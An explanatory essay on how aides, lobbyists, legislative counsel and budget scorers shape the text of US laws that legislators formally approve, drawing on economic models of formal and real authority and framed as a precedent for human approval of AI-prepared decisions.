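# Staff-drafted and lobbyist-written laws as a precedent for nominal human authority

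## Who decides on a law and who writes it

A law usually begins as a bill, a written proposal that has no force until a legislature approves it. Elected legislators can approve or reject bills, but few write any. Aides, government lawyers, civil servants, companies and campaign groups produce most of the text, and other aides condense it into the page or two that a legislator reads before the vote. A senator might vote yes on a bill that a lobbyist thought of, a committee's lawyers wrote and an assistant summarised for her. She has then made law in the legal sense, because the text would bind nobody without her vote and those of her colleagues. Whether she decided what the law would be is less clear, and depends on what she knew about the text and whether she could have changed it.

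People who study artificial intelligence now ask how much control a human really keeps when approving decisions prepared by an AI system. Legislatures have worked this way with human drafters for more than a century, so scholars have a long record to study.

### From idea to signature

The US Congress is a good place to study how this work is divided because researchers have interviewed many of its staff. *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman 2015) draws on those interviews and on Sitaraman's own time as senior counsel to a senator. One of the bills it traces concerned compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order.

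Congressional staff have told interviewers that they get ideas for laws from newspapers, court cases, lobbyists, the White House and Sunday-school teachers. The pharmacy bill was a response to an outbreak of fungal meningitis in which thirty-two people died in 2012. Investigators traced the outbreak to drugs from a single compounding centre, and the Senate committee responsible for health then decided to act.

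No law specifies what instructions a legislator must give the person who writes the bill. In one survey that Sitaraman cites, most staff said their members were involved at the level of abstract policy, well above that of wording. Staff do almost all the drafting. For the pharmacy bill, aides from both parties worked through the spring of 2013, met the affected industries and experts, and posted a draft online for comment before any senator had introduced it. They could also consult legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers each chamber employs to turn instructions into bill text, though no rule requires anyone to do so.

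The first step that only a legislator can take is introducing the bill. The member who does so becomes its sponsor, whoever wrote it. Four senators introduced the revised pharmacy text in May 2013. A committee of members then examines a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee's staff organise the work and write nearly all of the report that explains the bill to everyone else. Only members may propose amendments, but their aides draft them, sometimes with outside help.

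The pharmacy bill shows that most of the real rewriting can happen outside the official amending stage. The bill cleared the Senate committee and then stalled. Senate committee staff and their counterparts in the House of Representatives negotiated a text that both chambers could accept, and senators introduced it as a new bill in September 2013, before either chamber had voted on the old one.

Both chambers must pass the same text, and only members can vote. A member whose aides have not briefed her may have only a short summary from her party's staff just off the chamber floor. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, after agencies and White House staff have reviewed the text and recommended what to do. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Obama signed the pharmacy law in November 2013.

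The law requires a legislator to introduce the bill, vote on it in committee, move any amendment and vote at the end, but it does not require her to have written or read the text at any stage.

### Formal and real authority

Economists who study organisations describe this gap by distinguishing formal authority from real authority, and have built formal models of it. Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. A person can have one without the other. A British bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused assent since 1708, so the Crown has formal authority and no real authority. An aide whose recommendations a senator always follows is in the opposite position, because he has no vote but may control the senator's.

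Suppose a senator approves every draft her aide gives her. He may know her views well and write what she would have written with more time, in which case she has saved herself some work and given up nothing she cares about. Or he may write what he prefers without her noticing. Her voting record looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to find occasions when the drafter and the legislator wanted different things and see whose wish prevailed, or at least find out whether the legislator could have discovered the difference and acted on it. Counting how many bills outsiders wrote, or how many pages members skipped, does not distinguish the two cases.

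### What a legislator can hand over

It also matters what a legislator delegates, and the least she can delegate is wording. In 1913 the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing for professional drafters, gave the example of a legislator who writes "restriction of trade" in a bill when the Supreme Court has already settled the meaning of "restraint of trade". A drafter who corrects the phrase serves the legislator's purpose better than her own wording did. The law governing the House's drafting office describes this kind of help. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2004), it defines the office's task as the "clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies", which implies that someone else has already chosen the policies.

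A legislator gives away more authority when she sets a goal and lets the drafter choose how to reach it. In 1916 Thomas Parkinson, a Columbia University law professor, advised Congress on a bill to keep the products of child labour out of interstate commerce. The sponsors had chosen the goal, but Parkinson told them that the law must either entrust enforcement to the Department of Labor or set up a new bureau there with full power to make rules. Who enforces such a law, and with what powers, strongly affects how many factories stop employing children, and few people would call that choice a matter of phrasing.

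The goal of a law can also come from outside the legislature. Sitaraman mentions a bill on legal protection for designs that followed an article by Jeannie Suk, a Harvard professor who reportedly helped to write the bill. A legislator who hears such a proposal, weighs it and agrees is doing her job as a representative, and it hardly matters where the idea came from. She gives up the choice of goal only if she adopts someone else's without asking whether it deserves a law.

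In practice these categories overlap. *Resurrecting the Trinity of Legislative Constitutionalism* (Baumann 2025) compares two models of professional drafting available to American reformers in the 1910s. Wisconsin's drafters worked only from detailed written instructions signed by a legislator, and could make no suggestions about a bill's contents. The British government's drafter, as the British ambassador James Bryce told New York lawyers in 1908, had to warn the minister of every consequence a proposal would have for the rest of the law and guide him to the best way of getting what he wanted. Wisconsin's rule protects the legislator's authority more visibly, but leaves her to discover the consequences alone. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter* describes the job as fitting a new measure into existing law without side effects. To do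 that, a drafter must form a view of what the measure is for, which goes beyond choosing its wording.

### Where the text comes from

Bills reach a legislature from its own staff, the executive and outside groups. Sitaraman cites a survey in which congressional staff attributed 25% of first drafts to the White House and agencies and 34% to outside groups and policy experts, which leaves about two-fifths to Congress itself. These are estimates by insiders, who have some reason to exaggerate their own part, and they cover only first drafts. Even so, they make it hard to argue that outside authorship is rare.

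The three sources differ in whom they serve and who can punish them. Staff inside the legislature answer to legislators, though often to only one. A member hires and can dismiss her personal aides. Committee staff, the specialists who write much of the important text, work for the committee's chair or its senior minority member, so an ordinary member who relies on them is relying on people loyal to a colleague. Legislative counsel serve the whole chamber, and the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel promises its clients a lawyer's confidentiality and neutrality between parties.

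Executive drafters answer to a president or a minister. They often know the subject better than anyone in the legislature. Because they will have to apply the law, they have reason to make it workable, but also to give themselves the powers they want. Legislators can question them, cut their budgets or rewrite their drafts, but cannot fire them as they could an aide. Voters can hold them accountable only through the elected head of the government.

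An outside group holds no public office and owes its loyalty to its members, clients or shareholders. If it supplies a misleading draft, a legislator can usually do no more than stop trusting it. That threat has some force because lobbyists with a bad reputation lose access, but it works poorly when nobody knows who wrote the text. Sitaraman observes that legislators dislike admitting that an interest group drafted their bill.

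### How Congress acquired its own drafters

Congress had no professional drafters for its first 130 years. Members, their few aides, executive agencies and outsiders all wrote bills, and the results were often unclear or inconsistent, as Senator Chuck Grassley recalled on the Senate floor (Grassley (2019), in *100th Anniversary of the Office of the Legislative Counsel*). In 1913 the committees of both chambers had only about 300 aides in total, most of them clerks, according to Yin (2013), in *Legislative Gridlock and Nonpartisan Staff*.

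The push for something better came from Wisconsin, where Charles McCarthy had founded a legislative reference bureau in 1901 after watching a legislator ask a library for material on railroads and give up at the sight of the pile of books. John Nelson, a Wisconsin congressman, wanted a similar bureau to give Congress expert help with its bills, and he had expert help in writing the bill to create it. According to the House Committee on the Library's *Congressional Reference Bureau* (1912), Nelson said he went to McCarthy and prepared the bill with him. Herbert Putnam, the Librarian of Congress, whose library was to house the bureau, told the committee that he had advised on a later version and that it embodied his best opinion.

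Hardly anyone objected to giving Congress a reference service, but Yin records disagreement over whether it also needed a bill-drafting service, and whether that service should be neutral or serve each party separately. Robert La Follette's bill, the leading one in the Senate, would have let the president appoint the chief draftsman. Senator Robert Owen went further and proposed a corps of professors to counsel Congress, so that the people would have both elected and expert representatives. He later narrowed his bill to suit his colleagues, but when it reached the floor in July 1913, Senator Augustus Bacon of Georgia called it the most astonishing legislation he had ever heard proposed there. He said senators who needed a "schoolmaster" to teach them to draft a bill should go home and make way for people who could do the work. The bill died, but in 1914 La Follette saved the reference service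 by attaching it to a spending bill.

The reformers' second attempt relied on demonstration. In 1916 Parkinson's Columbia colleague Middleton Beaman began drafting for House committees, above all the one that wrote tax law. The income tax of 1913 had been notoriously hard to follow, and the First World War made revenue urgent. The tax committee's chairman, Claude Kitchin, had opposed a drafting bureau with professors on its staff, but Beaman's work changed his mind. Congress created a Legislative Drafting Service in the Revenue Act of 1918, which became law in February 1919. *Public Laws* reprints the provision, under which the presiding officer of each chamber, instead of the president, would appoint one draftsman "without reference to political affiliations". Beaman and Parkinson took the two posts, and in 1924 the service became the Offices of the Legislative Counsel.

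The objection continued after the drafting office was founded. In 1923 Representative Thomas Sisson of Mississippi proposed removing the drafters' funding, arguing that voters do not expect the people they elect "to employ other people to do their thinking". Bacon had defended the competence of senators, but Sisson's objection was about representation, which is harder to answer. The best reply available to his opponents was that members had never done all the drafting themselves, and that without its own drafters, Congress would keep taking text from agencies and interested outsiders. Congress acted on similar reasoning in 1946, when it authorised professional staff for its committees. Yin notes that this was partly to gain expertise that did not depend on the executive or on private interests.

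Sisson's fear had some basis, though. The 1919 law gave the drafters the job of drafting, but Baumann found some five hundred opinions and memoranda, most of them on constitutional questions, that the two offices wrote between 1919 and 1969 without a mandate to do so. In May 1929 the Senate debated whether to leave noncitizens out of the census count. David Reed of Pennsylvania, whose name was on the severe immigration law of 1924, said his whole outlook inclined him to vote for the exclusion. He voted against it because a memorandum from the Senate's drafting office had persuaded him that it was unconstitutional, and the measure failed. Some 25 years later Senator Francis Case gave up his proposal for a presidential vote in the District of Columbia after the same office advised against it as unconstitutional.

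Because the advice prevailed in both cases, they don't show how often senators ignored it. They also don't show drafters getting their way without senators noticing. Reed knew what the memorandum argued, named it when a colleague demanded his authority, and was free to vote the other way. But he relied on others to answer one question, whether the Constitution allowed the exclusion, and their answer decided his vote.

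## Why preparing a proposal gives power over the decision

David Reed deferred to the Senate's drafting office in 1929 because its lawyers knew more about the constitutional question than he did. Knowledge is one source of a drafter's power. A drafter may also have power because nobody else can put a proposal to the vote, or because he does work that a legislator has no time to do. Economists and political scientists have modeled all three situations.

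### When the adviser knows more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, the agent. Several projects are available. They look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would do real harm, so someone who has learned nothing does better to choose none than to pick at random. Both the principal and the agent can do research, which reveals either the value of every project or nothing. The principal's research succeeds with probability E, and the agent's with probability e.

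If the principal's research succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent prefers. If only the agent's research succeeds, he recommends the project he likes best. She accepts it because the model assumes that his favourite is worth something to her on average, while a refusal leaves her with nothing. If both fail, no project goes ahead. The agent has real authority when she accepts his proposal without knowing enough to judge it, which happens with probability (1−E)e.

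If a senator has time to master one bill in ten (E = 0.1) and her aide masters nine in ten (e = 0.9), the aide has real authority over (1 − E) × e = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the bills. The senator has the legal right to decide all of them, but she decides only 10% for herself, and on the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act.

How much the senator loses by this depends on how often she and the aide want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence, and in the simplest version of their model it is the probability that one project is best for both. If it is 0.7, the aide's recommendation is also the senator's best option on 0.81 × 0.7, or about 57% of the bills. Adding the 10% she masters herself, she gets what she would have chosen with full knowledge on about 67%. On another 24%, the aide gets his preferred option instead of hers. If he shared her aims completely, that 24% would fall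 to zero, but he would still have real authority over 81% of the bills, so the size of a drafter's real authority does not show how much harm it does.

The senator might respond by checking more of his work, but that can backfire. The aide gains from his research only when she relies on it, and every bill she masters herself is one on which his recommendation counts for nothing. In the model he works up to the point where

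(1−E)b = g′(e)

Here b is his benefit from getting his favourite project, and g′(e) is the burden on him of a little more effort. When E rises, the left-hand side shrinks and he puts in less effort.

Suppose the aide responds to the senator's effort so that e always equals 1−E, which fits the figures above. The senator triples her effort and now masters three bills in ten. If the aide kept working as before, she would get her best option on 74% of the bills. But his success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.7, so she gets it on only 64%, slightly less than before she increased her effort. The share of bills on which neither can act rises from 9% to 21%. She would have to master nearly half of the bills herself to do better than at the start. With other numbers, modest supervision would be worthwhile, so the model shows only that checking can lose part of its benefit when the aide works less in response.

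Whether a senator's checking weakens her aide's initiative depends on what she checks for. Aghion and Tirole contrast overruling a subordinate's proposals with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In ordinary monitoring, more checking makes people behave better. A senator can therefore forbid her aide to insert clauses for a friend's company without worrying about his initiative, but if she reworks his whole analysis of a pension bill, he may do less analysis next time.

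Aghion and Tirole also identify what increases the agent's share of real authority. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each, and a deadline shortens her investigation. If she trusts the agent enough, she accepts his proposal without investigating. An agent whose aims differ from hers may withhold information that would help her investigate, since a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. This suggests that legislative drafters have the most real authority over members who cover many subjects, on technical bills, and late in the session. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that choose which options a manager sees while the manager keeps the right to sign off.

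The model covers a single decision, but a senator and her aide work together for years, so both have a reputation to protect. An aide who passes off his own wishes as hers could lose his job if she notices. The senator can benefit from her reputation too. Aghion and Tirole sketch how a superior known for overruling people only on important matters keeps them working hard on the rest. Her veto can also protect her when she knows little. If she suspects that one of the options would hurt her, she can refuse to approve anything until the aide proves that his proposal is a different one. This works only if he can give her evidence she can check.

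A legislature also has hundreds of principals, who disagree with each other. That makes it more likely that one of them will study a bill and block it, but it also lets a clever adviser play them off against each other. Aghion and Tirole mention both possibilities and do not settle which is stronger. When a bill fails, the old law stays in force, whereas a refusal in the basic model leaves the principal with nothing. The quality of the old law affects how much a proposer can get.

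### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a proposer who has power even though everyone is fully informed. Their main example is a local referendum on a school budget. A superintendent or school board proposes a figure, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a level fixed by law, the status quo. The proposer, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget possible, and nobody else may propose one. There is only one vote, and voters do not bargain.

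Suppose a budget can be any figure from 0 to 100. Each voter prefers one figure and likes a budget less the further it is from that figure in either direction. The median voter, who has half of the other voters on each side of her, wants 50. The status quo is 20, and the proposer wants 90.

The median voter wants 50 and the status quo is 20, so she will accept anything up to 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is. Everyone who wants more than 50 also prefers 80 to 20. If an indifferent voter votes yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, a proposal of 80 passes and a proposal of 81 fails. The proposer therefore asks for 80. A majority would have preferred 50, but the proposer does not offer it. The median voter casts the deciding vote and knows everything about the proposal, but she ends up exactly as well off as under the status quo.

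If the status quo is 45, the median voter, who wants 50, will accept nothing above 55. Raising the status quo from 20 to 45 has therefore lowered the approved budget from 80 to 55. In general, if the median voter wants m and the status quo q is lower, the highest budget that passes is 2m−q. Once q falls to 10, the proposer gets the full 90 he wants, and once q reaches 50, no increase can pass. A proposer therefore gains from a bad status quo, which is why people who want to add provisions are attracted to bills that Congress must pass to keep government offices open.

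Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off if the school board may levy some tax without their consent than if every tax needs it. When no funding is guaranteed, rejecting the board's proposal leaves the schools with no money, and most voters will accept a very large budget to avoid that. Requiring their consent for every tax can therefore give voters more formal authority but less real authority. In the 1970s Congress was considering bills that would have made agencies justify their programmes from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies whose programmes a majority would never allow to lapse, especially if overworked committees grew lax.

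Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test. Oregon let each school district raise, without a vote, a sum based on its 1916 finances plus 6% a year. If voters got the budget they wanted, the 1916 base should not affect spending. If the board controls the proposal, districts with a large 1916 base should spend less than similar districts with a small one, because their voters lose less by rejecting what the board proposes. They were still preparing this test when they published, so their paper gives no evidence that the prediction is correct.

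Much of the proposer's advantage disappears if any member may amend the proposal. Someone moves to replace 80 with 50, which beats every other figure in a straight vote. The proposer still prefers 50 to the status quo, so he brings the bill, but he has lost the extra 30. He can still choose to propose nothing. Suppose he wants 30 and the status quo is 20. An amended bill would end at 50, which is 20 away from what he wants, while the status quo is only 10 away. He therefore holds the bill back, although a majority wants the change, and members cannot amend a bill that was never proposed.

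Amending also takes work, because somebody has to know that 50 is possible, write the text and get a vote on it. The order of votes matters too. Theorists had argued that a proposer has much less influence over people who vote strategically, meaning that they look ahead and sometimes vote against what they like best to get a better final result. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this work covered only one type of agenda and that Congress often uses other types, which influence the outcome more even when everyone votes strategically.

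A rival proposer can restrain the first one, as an amendment would. If the rival wants a low budget and offers 30, the median voter prefers it to 80, because 30 is closer to her ideal of 50. The original proposer must then offer less than 70 to win, the rival must respond, and the offers move towards 50. But this requires the rival to want something different. If two industry groups both want 90, neither gains by undercutting the other, and 80 still passes. Ten drafters who share an interest may therefore be no more restrained than one. Romer and Rosenthal left open how much of the proposer's power survives when groups must spend money and effort to compete for his position.

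Legislators usually have more options than voters in a referendum. They can trade votes, form coalitions and write alternatives, as Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged, so the assumption of a single proposer often fails. It is most accurate when a procedural rule or a deadline prevents changes to the text.

Repeated dealings let members reject a bad offer and wait for a better one, but this does not necessarily protect them if the same person makes every offer. Suppose three districts each receive 30 from a fund of 90, and the proposer wants the money for himself. He first offers the districts 31, 31 and 0, and the two that gain outvote the third. He then offers 32, 0 and 1, and finally 0, 1 and 2. Two districts gain each time, so these offers also pass, and the proposer ends up with 87 of the 90.

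These voters look only one step ahead, but looking further would not be enough to protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models voters who anticipate later proposals and a proposer who cannot bind herself to any promise. She still obtains her favourite outcome, whatever the initial status quo. The result needs a condition on preferences that holds in many settings with rich choices, including the division of money. It would not let the school board in the earlier example go beyond 80, because no majority wants to move the budget from 80 to 90. Bills that distribute money among many places are more exposed, and there the chance for someone else to make a proposal protects legislators.

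### Help for people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, which would be a waste if lobbying were a way of buying votes or changing minds. The evidence for buying votes is also weak. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) cites an estimate that farm groups influenced votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their donations by only $180, and points out that most people could afford a vote at that price. Groups with no campaign money to offer still get meetings.

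Hall and Deardorff explain this by treating lobbying as a subsidy. They assume that a legislator must work to influence policy, because voting alone achieves little. She has limited time and staff, and cares about several issues, some more than others. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can offer research, draft amendments, speeches and information about how colleagues will vote. He gives these to legislators who already share his goals. His help doesn't change her opinions, but it lets her do more work on that issue.

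Suppose a representative's office has 100 hours to divide between clean air and everything else. Hall and Deardorff describe her preferences with the formula

U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A is progress on clean air, O is progress on other issues, w is the weight she gives to clean air, and ρ reflects how willing she is to trade one for the other. If an hour of work produces one unit of progress, w is one third, and ρ is one half, she does best by spending 25 hours on clean air and 75 on other issues.

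An environmental group now gives her office 20 hours of finished work on clean air with no conditions. With 120 hours' worth of work in total, she prefers 30 hours on clean air and 90 on other things, so she cuts her own staff's work on clean air from 25 hours to 10 and moves the other 15 elsewhere. The group's 20 hours have increased the work on clean air by only 5. A colleague who cares more about clean air, with w at 3, would have spent 75 hours on it without the gift. The same gift raises that to 90, a gain of 15. This is why it makes sense to lobby the strongest supporters.

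Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the help grows with the legislator's own effort. A lobbyist can write an amendment but cannot move it, and the legislator's staff have to work with him on it. Suppose the group supplies one hour for each hour the first representative's staff spend on clean air. She now raises her staff's hours on the subject from 25 to 40, and the group's 40 bring the total to 80. Work on everything else falls from 75 hours to 60. Her office's priorities have changed, although her views on clean air and the other issues have not. The fall in other work depends on ρ. If she were much less willing to trade one issue for another, she would use some of the help to do more work on both.

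The theory predicts that lobbyists will rarely bother with opponents, will favour committee leaders because they can achieve more with the same help, and will affect what legislators work on more than how they vote. Studies that look only for changed votes will therefore underestimate what lobbyists achieve. Hall and Deardorff do expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator cares little about an issue, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, but they think these conditions seldom occur together. The subsidy idea also suggests that ready-made text should appeal most to legislators with few resources of their own. Hertel-Fernandez found this pattern in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, which studied bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators.

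On this account, a legislator can accept a lobbyist's help, follow her own convictions and still represent her constituents unequally. Business groups can afford to give more help than most others, so their issues get more of her time. Constituents lose out if their problems were low on her list and her staff never got to them. Neither she nor they are likely to know this, and she could sincerely deny that lobbyists had influenced her.

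All this assumes that the representative and the lobbyist want the same thing. If they do, Hall and Deardorff argue, he has no reason to mislead her and serves himself best by giving her good information. But they concede that two people can share a goal and disagree about the details, and that lobbyists may then have reason to mislead. This is a serious exception for drafters, because they supply the details. A manufacturer may sincerely support a limit on air pollution and write the limit so that its own factories already meet it and its competitors' do not. The representative gets somewhat cleaner air, but she also gives one company a market advantage she never intended. To prevent this she needs to understand the text, which puts her back in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal.

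A legislator has some protection against being misled, because a lie can ruin a lobbyist's reputation. Hall and Deardorff add that most groups reveal what they want in public testimony, reports and press releases, so she can usually tell whether she shares a group's goal. She learns less from testimony about what a particular clause will do.

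## Congressional staff and professional drafters

A member of Congress who wants to know what a clause will do usually asks an aide, and the aide may ask a lawyer in one of the drafting offices. The member's protection against a misleading draft depends on the quality of their advice. Since the 1970s, scholars have interviewed or surveyed a few hundred of these aides and lawyers to find out who decides what.

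### Who does what

The fullest account of this work is Gluck and Bressman's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), for which they questioned 137 congressional staff members over five months in 2011 and 2012. The respondents worked for 26 committees and for the two chambers' drafting offices, and were split about evenly between the chambers and between the parties. All answered the same 171 questions and could add whatever they liked. Gluck and Bressman chose staff because members do not do the drafting. Most of the questions concerned the rules by which judges interpret laws, but respondents kept bringing up other influences on their work, such as rivalry between committees. Bressman and Gluck's second article under the same title (2014) covers those influences.

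A member's personal office deals with voters at home and has to follow every subject on which she votes. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent full-time aides, while a senator's budget depends on the size of her state and its distance from Washington. The chief of staff and the legislative director turn what voters, interest groups and researchers send into a recommendation, such as a yes vote. Many of the aides below them are young and have no legal training.

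Committee aides know their subjects well, but they told Bressman and Gluck that they sometimes contort a bill's wording to keep an issue, and oversight of the agency that handles it, within their committee's jurisdiction. Party leaders' aides also draft legislation, and they care more about closing a deal than about clear wording.

Most aides, whoever employs them, leave the final wording to legislative counsel. They send counsel an outline, often in bullet points, and counsel return a text. Sometimes the two sides then pass it back and forth, especially if the aide is a lawyer. *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck, 2020) describes this routine, based on interviews with more than twenty people in Congress's nonpartisan offices between 2017 and 2019. Cross and Gluck also interviewed twenty partisan aides to check what the offices' employees said about themselves. Nearly every bill,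 resolution and amendment now goes through legislative counsel.

Other offices supply information and rulings. Parliamentarians, who keep each chamber's precedents, advise on which committee should get a bill and which amendments are in order. The Congressional Research Service answers questions on policy and law, and committees regularly paste passages of its work into their own reports. Cross and Gluck give these staff numbers for 2018 to 2020:

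| Office | Staff | Contribution to a law |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | about 620 | research and legal analysis |
| Congressional Budget Office | about 250 | estimates of what bills will cost |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | 69 | tax advice and revenue estimates |
| House legislative counsel | 56 attorneys | bill text |
| Senate legislative counsel | 34 attorneys | bill text |
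| Law Revision Counsel | 13 | arranging enacted laws by subject |

The article's abstract gives the size of the whole nonpartisan workforce as more than 4,000, while the body gives the figure as more than 5,000. On either count, most of these people must work for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and has little to do with drafting. About ninety of them write the text of federal law.

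### Numbers and turnover

Congress was slow to hire experts. Cross and Gluck cite an estimate that it had no more than two hundred legislative professionals on staff in 1941. During the New Deal and the Second World War, members depended on agencies for much of their drafting, and many resented it. Committees had professional staff from 1946, but the law did not recognize House members' own professional aides until 1970. In that year's debate, Representative Thomas Rees complained that the California legislature, where he had served, had 46 attorneys to draft its bills, while the House had about 14. Since 1975, the House drafting office has quadrupled in size and the Senate's has nearly tripled.

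Total congressional staff grew quickly from the 1950s to the late 1970s, peaked in the 1980s and then shrank slightly. Demand for expert help kept rising. The research service handled about 1,100 requests a year in its early days, 36,000 by 1950 and more than 71,000 in fiscal year 2019. Congress also cut its own expertise in 1995 by closing the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since 1972.

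Staff tenure matters as much as staff numbers. Aides in members' offices stay three years on average, according to Cross and Gluck, whose figures rest partly on data for 2006 to 2016. The average is twelve or thirteen years at the research service and the tax committee, and about twice that for legislative counsel. A drafter may therefore have written the law that a bill amends when the aide now giving instructions was still at school. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the drafter is far more likely than the aide to know what each option would do, so the drafter's recommendation on technical questions will usually stand.

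### Policy and text

*The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (Nourse and Schacter 2002), which predates Gluck and Bressman's study, reports interviews with people who drafted for the Senate Judiciary Committee. It also found that staff, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the laws, and that the process varied a great deal from bill to bill. The drafters generally knew the rules judges use to interpret statutes but did not apply them systematically. Nourse and Schacter concluded that legislators care more about acting and reaching agreement than about the clear text that judges value. Members can therefore want a vague clause because a clearer one would lose votes. The study covered only one committee, and its business includes the courts, so its aides probably knew more than most about how judges read laws.

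The larger survey also found a division within the staff. Aides who help members make policy also write the committee reports that explain it, while nonpartisan professionals, who do not answer directly to members, often lead the drafting of the bill's text. One respondent said that legislative counsel draft everything and that no aide writes legislative language. Another put counsel's share at 99%.

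Suppose a senator wants to exempt small businesses from a new rule, and her aide writes "exempt small businesses" in his outline. The drafter has to decide whether "small" refers to staff or sales, what the limit is, which date to count on, and whether two firms with one owner are one business. A good drafter will ask, but if the aide has no answer or no time, the drafter picks something sensible, often by copying a definition from an existing law. The senator chose the policy, but the drafter's definition may determine whether a firm with 60 employees must comply.

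Members have more reason to worry about this because the drafters work in compartments, without a view of the whole. Committees have their own drafting habits, and some have their own manuals. Bressman and Gluck concluded that legislative counsel know less legal doctrine than judges assume and cannot coordinate the language of different committees. Judges often presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a law and that no phrase is redundant. Drafters knew both presumptions and ignored them. They ignored the second because repeating a phrase can satisfy a group that wants to see itself mentioned. A judge may therefore find a careful distinction between two clauses where the drafters intended none.

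Shobe (2014) is more optimistic, arguing that Congress once lacked the means to draft well but over forty years acquired professional researchers, neutral drafters and hundreds of specialised committee aides, who now produce carefully researched and clearly drafted statutes. Cross and Gluck agree that the professionals are skilled but think recent statutes contain more mistakes and gaps. They blame the way Congress now passes its major laws, in very long bills that leaders negotiate outside the usual committee stages. Both views can be right, because a drafting service of ninety lawyers can improve ordinary bills and still have too little time to fix a deal that leaders struck the night before.

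### Writing to the estimate

The Congressional Budget Office influences the text of bills through its cost estimates, although it does not write bills. It estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves, and House and Senate rules require committees to publish the estimate, which congressional staff call the score. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate the revenue effects of tax provisions. A high score can keep a bill from passing, so aides ask the office for confidential preliminary estimates and revise the text before a score is published.

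About 15% of the survey's respondents brought up the budget office unprompted. One told Bressman and Gluck that on tax and spending bills "we work back and retrofit the policy to the score", starting from a figure fixed in advance and sending draft after draft. Another said it was extremely common for his colleagues to have to repeatedly find out how the budget office read a provision and then rewrite it.

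A bill's cost estimate also affects how precisely the bill is written. One drafter said that legislators sometimes leave a point ambiguous because settling it would change the estimate. Another said he could not end a list with a catch-all phrase, even when he did not mean the list to be complete, because the phrase would raise the estimate.

Suppose a bill pays for "wheelchairs, walkers and similar equipment". The cost estimate must allow for everything that "similar equipment" might include, so an aide deletes the phrase to bring the estimate down to a target. Years later a patient asks for a motorised scooter. Judges often presume that a list in a statute is complete, and a judge who does so here will conclude that Congress meant to exclude scooters, although no member decided that.

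Members of Congress set the spending target themselves, and they created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 because they suspected that the executive branch's estimates depended on how much the president liked a bill. An independent estimate lets them check the claims an agency or outside group makes for its proposal. The budget committees may legally substitute their own figure in most cases, but by convention they use the office's. Members have knowingly given up most of their real authority over the number while keeping formal authority.

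The Congressional Budget Office built up part of this authority itself. When President Carter sent Congress an energy plan, the office proposed to analyse it and persuaded the relevant committees to request the analysis. It then found that the administration had overstated the plan's effects. Because Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House, the finding earned the office a reputation for independence. In 1994 its unfavourable estimates contributed to the defeat of President Clinton's health reform. Congress can still act against the office. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution.

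### Changes after the vote

Staff also work on a law's text after Congress passes it. Congress passes laws as separate acts, many of which amend dozens of older ones. The thirteen lawyers of the Office of the Law Revision Counsel sort the acts' provisions by subject into the United States Code, the compilation that most lawyers consult. The Code has grown from fewer than 2,000 pages in 1926 to more than 50,000 now.

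Congress has voted to make 27 of the Code's subject titles law, so their wording is the law itself. The office prepares the bills for these titles and may correct grammar, clear up ambiguities or add definitions, but Congress has to pass the result. In the remaining titles, including the one that contains Medicare and the civil rights acts, the original acts are still the law and the Code is an edited copy. The office decides where new provisions go in that copy, inserts headings and adjusts cross-references, and Congress never votes on these edits.

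The office can also leave out provisions it does not consider general and permanent, or move them into notes. Cross and Gluck estimate that more than half of the enacted text is now in notes, where readers can easily miss it. The notes often contain a law's effective date, pilot programmes and findings, in which Congress explains why it acted.

Since the original acts remain valid, the editing does not directly change anyone's rights. It can do so indirectly, because judges sometimes treat a provision's place in the Code as a clue to what Congress meant. A lawyer in the office may have chosen that place only because the provision had to go somewhere. Cross and Gluck consider the arrangement legitimate, because Congress set up the office by law and can overrule it. But Congress has to notice the office's work to overrule it, and an interviewee told them that "No Members know we're here". The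 earlier arrangement was hardly better, since the West Publishing Company, a private legal publisher, more or less donated its services for some fifty years, and the Defense Department assigned 52 lawyers and about $3 million to the title on the armed forces.

### Justice Scalia and the committee reports

The best-known attack on the influence of staff came in a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's fee, *Blanchard v. Bergeron* (1989). Arthur Blanchard had won $10,000 in damages after a sheriff's deputy beat him in a Louisiana bar, and federal law let the court order the losing side to pay him a reasonable attorney's fee. An appeals court capped that fee at 40% of the damages, the share he had promised his lawyer. The Supreme Court rejected the cap, partly because a Senate committee's report on the fee law had approved three lower-court decisions that conflicted with it.

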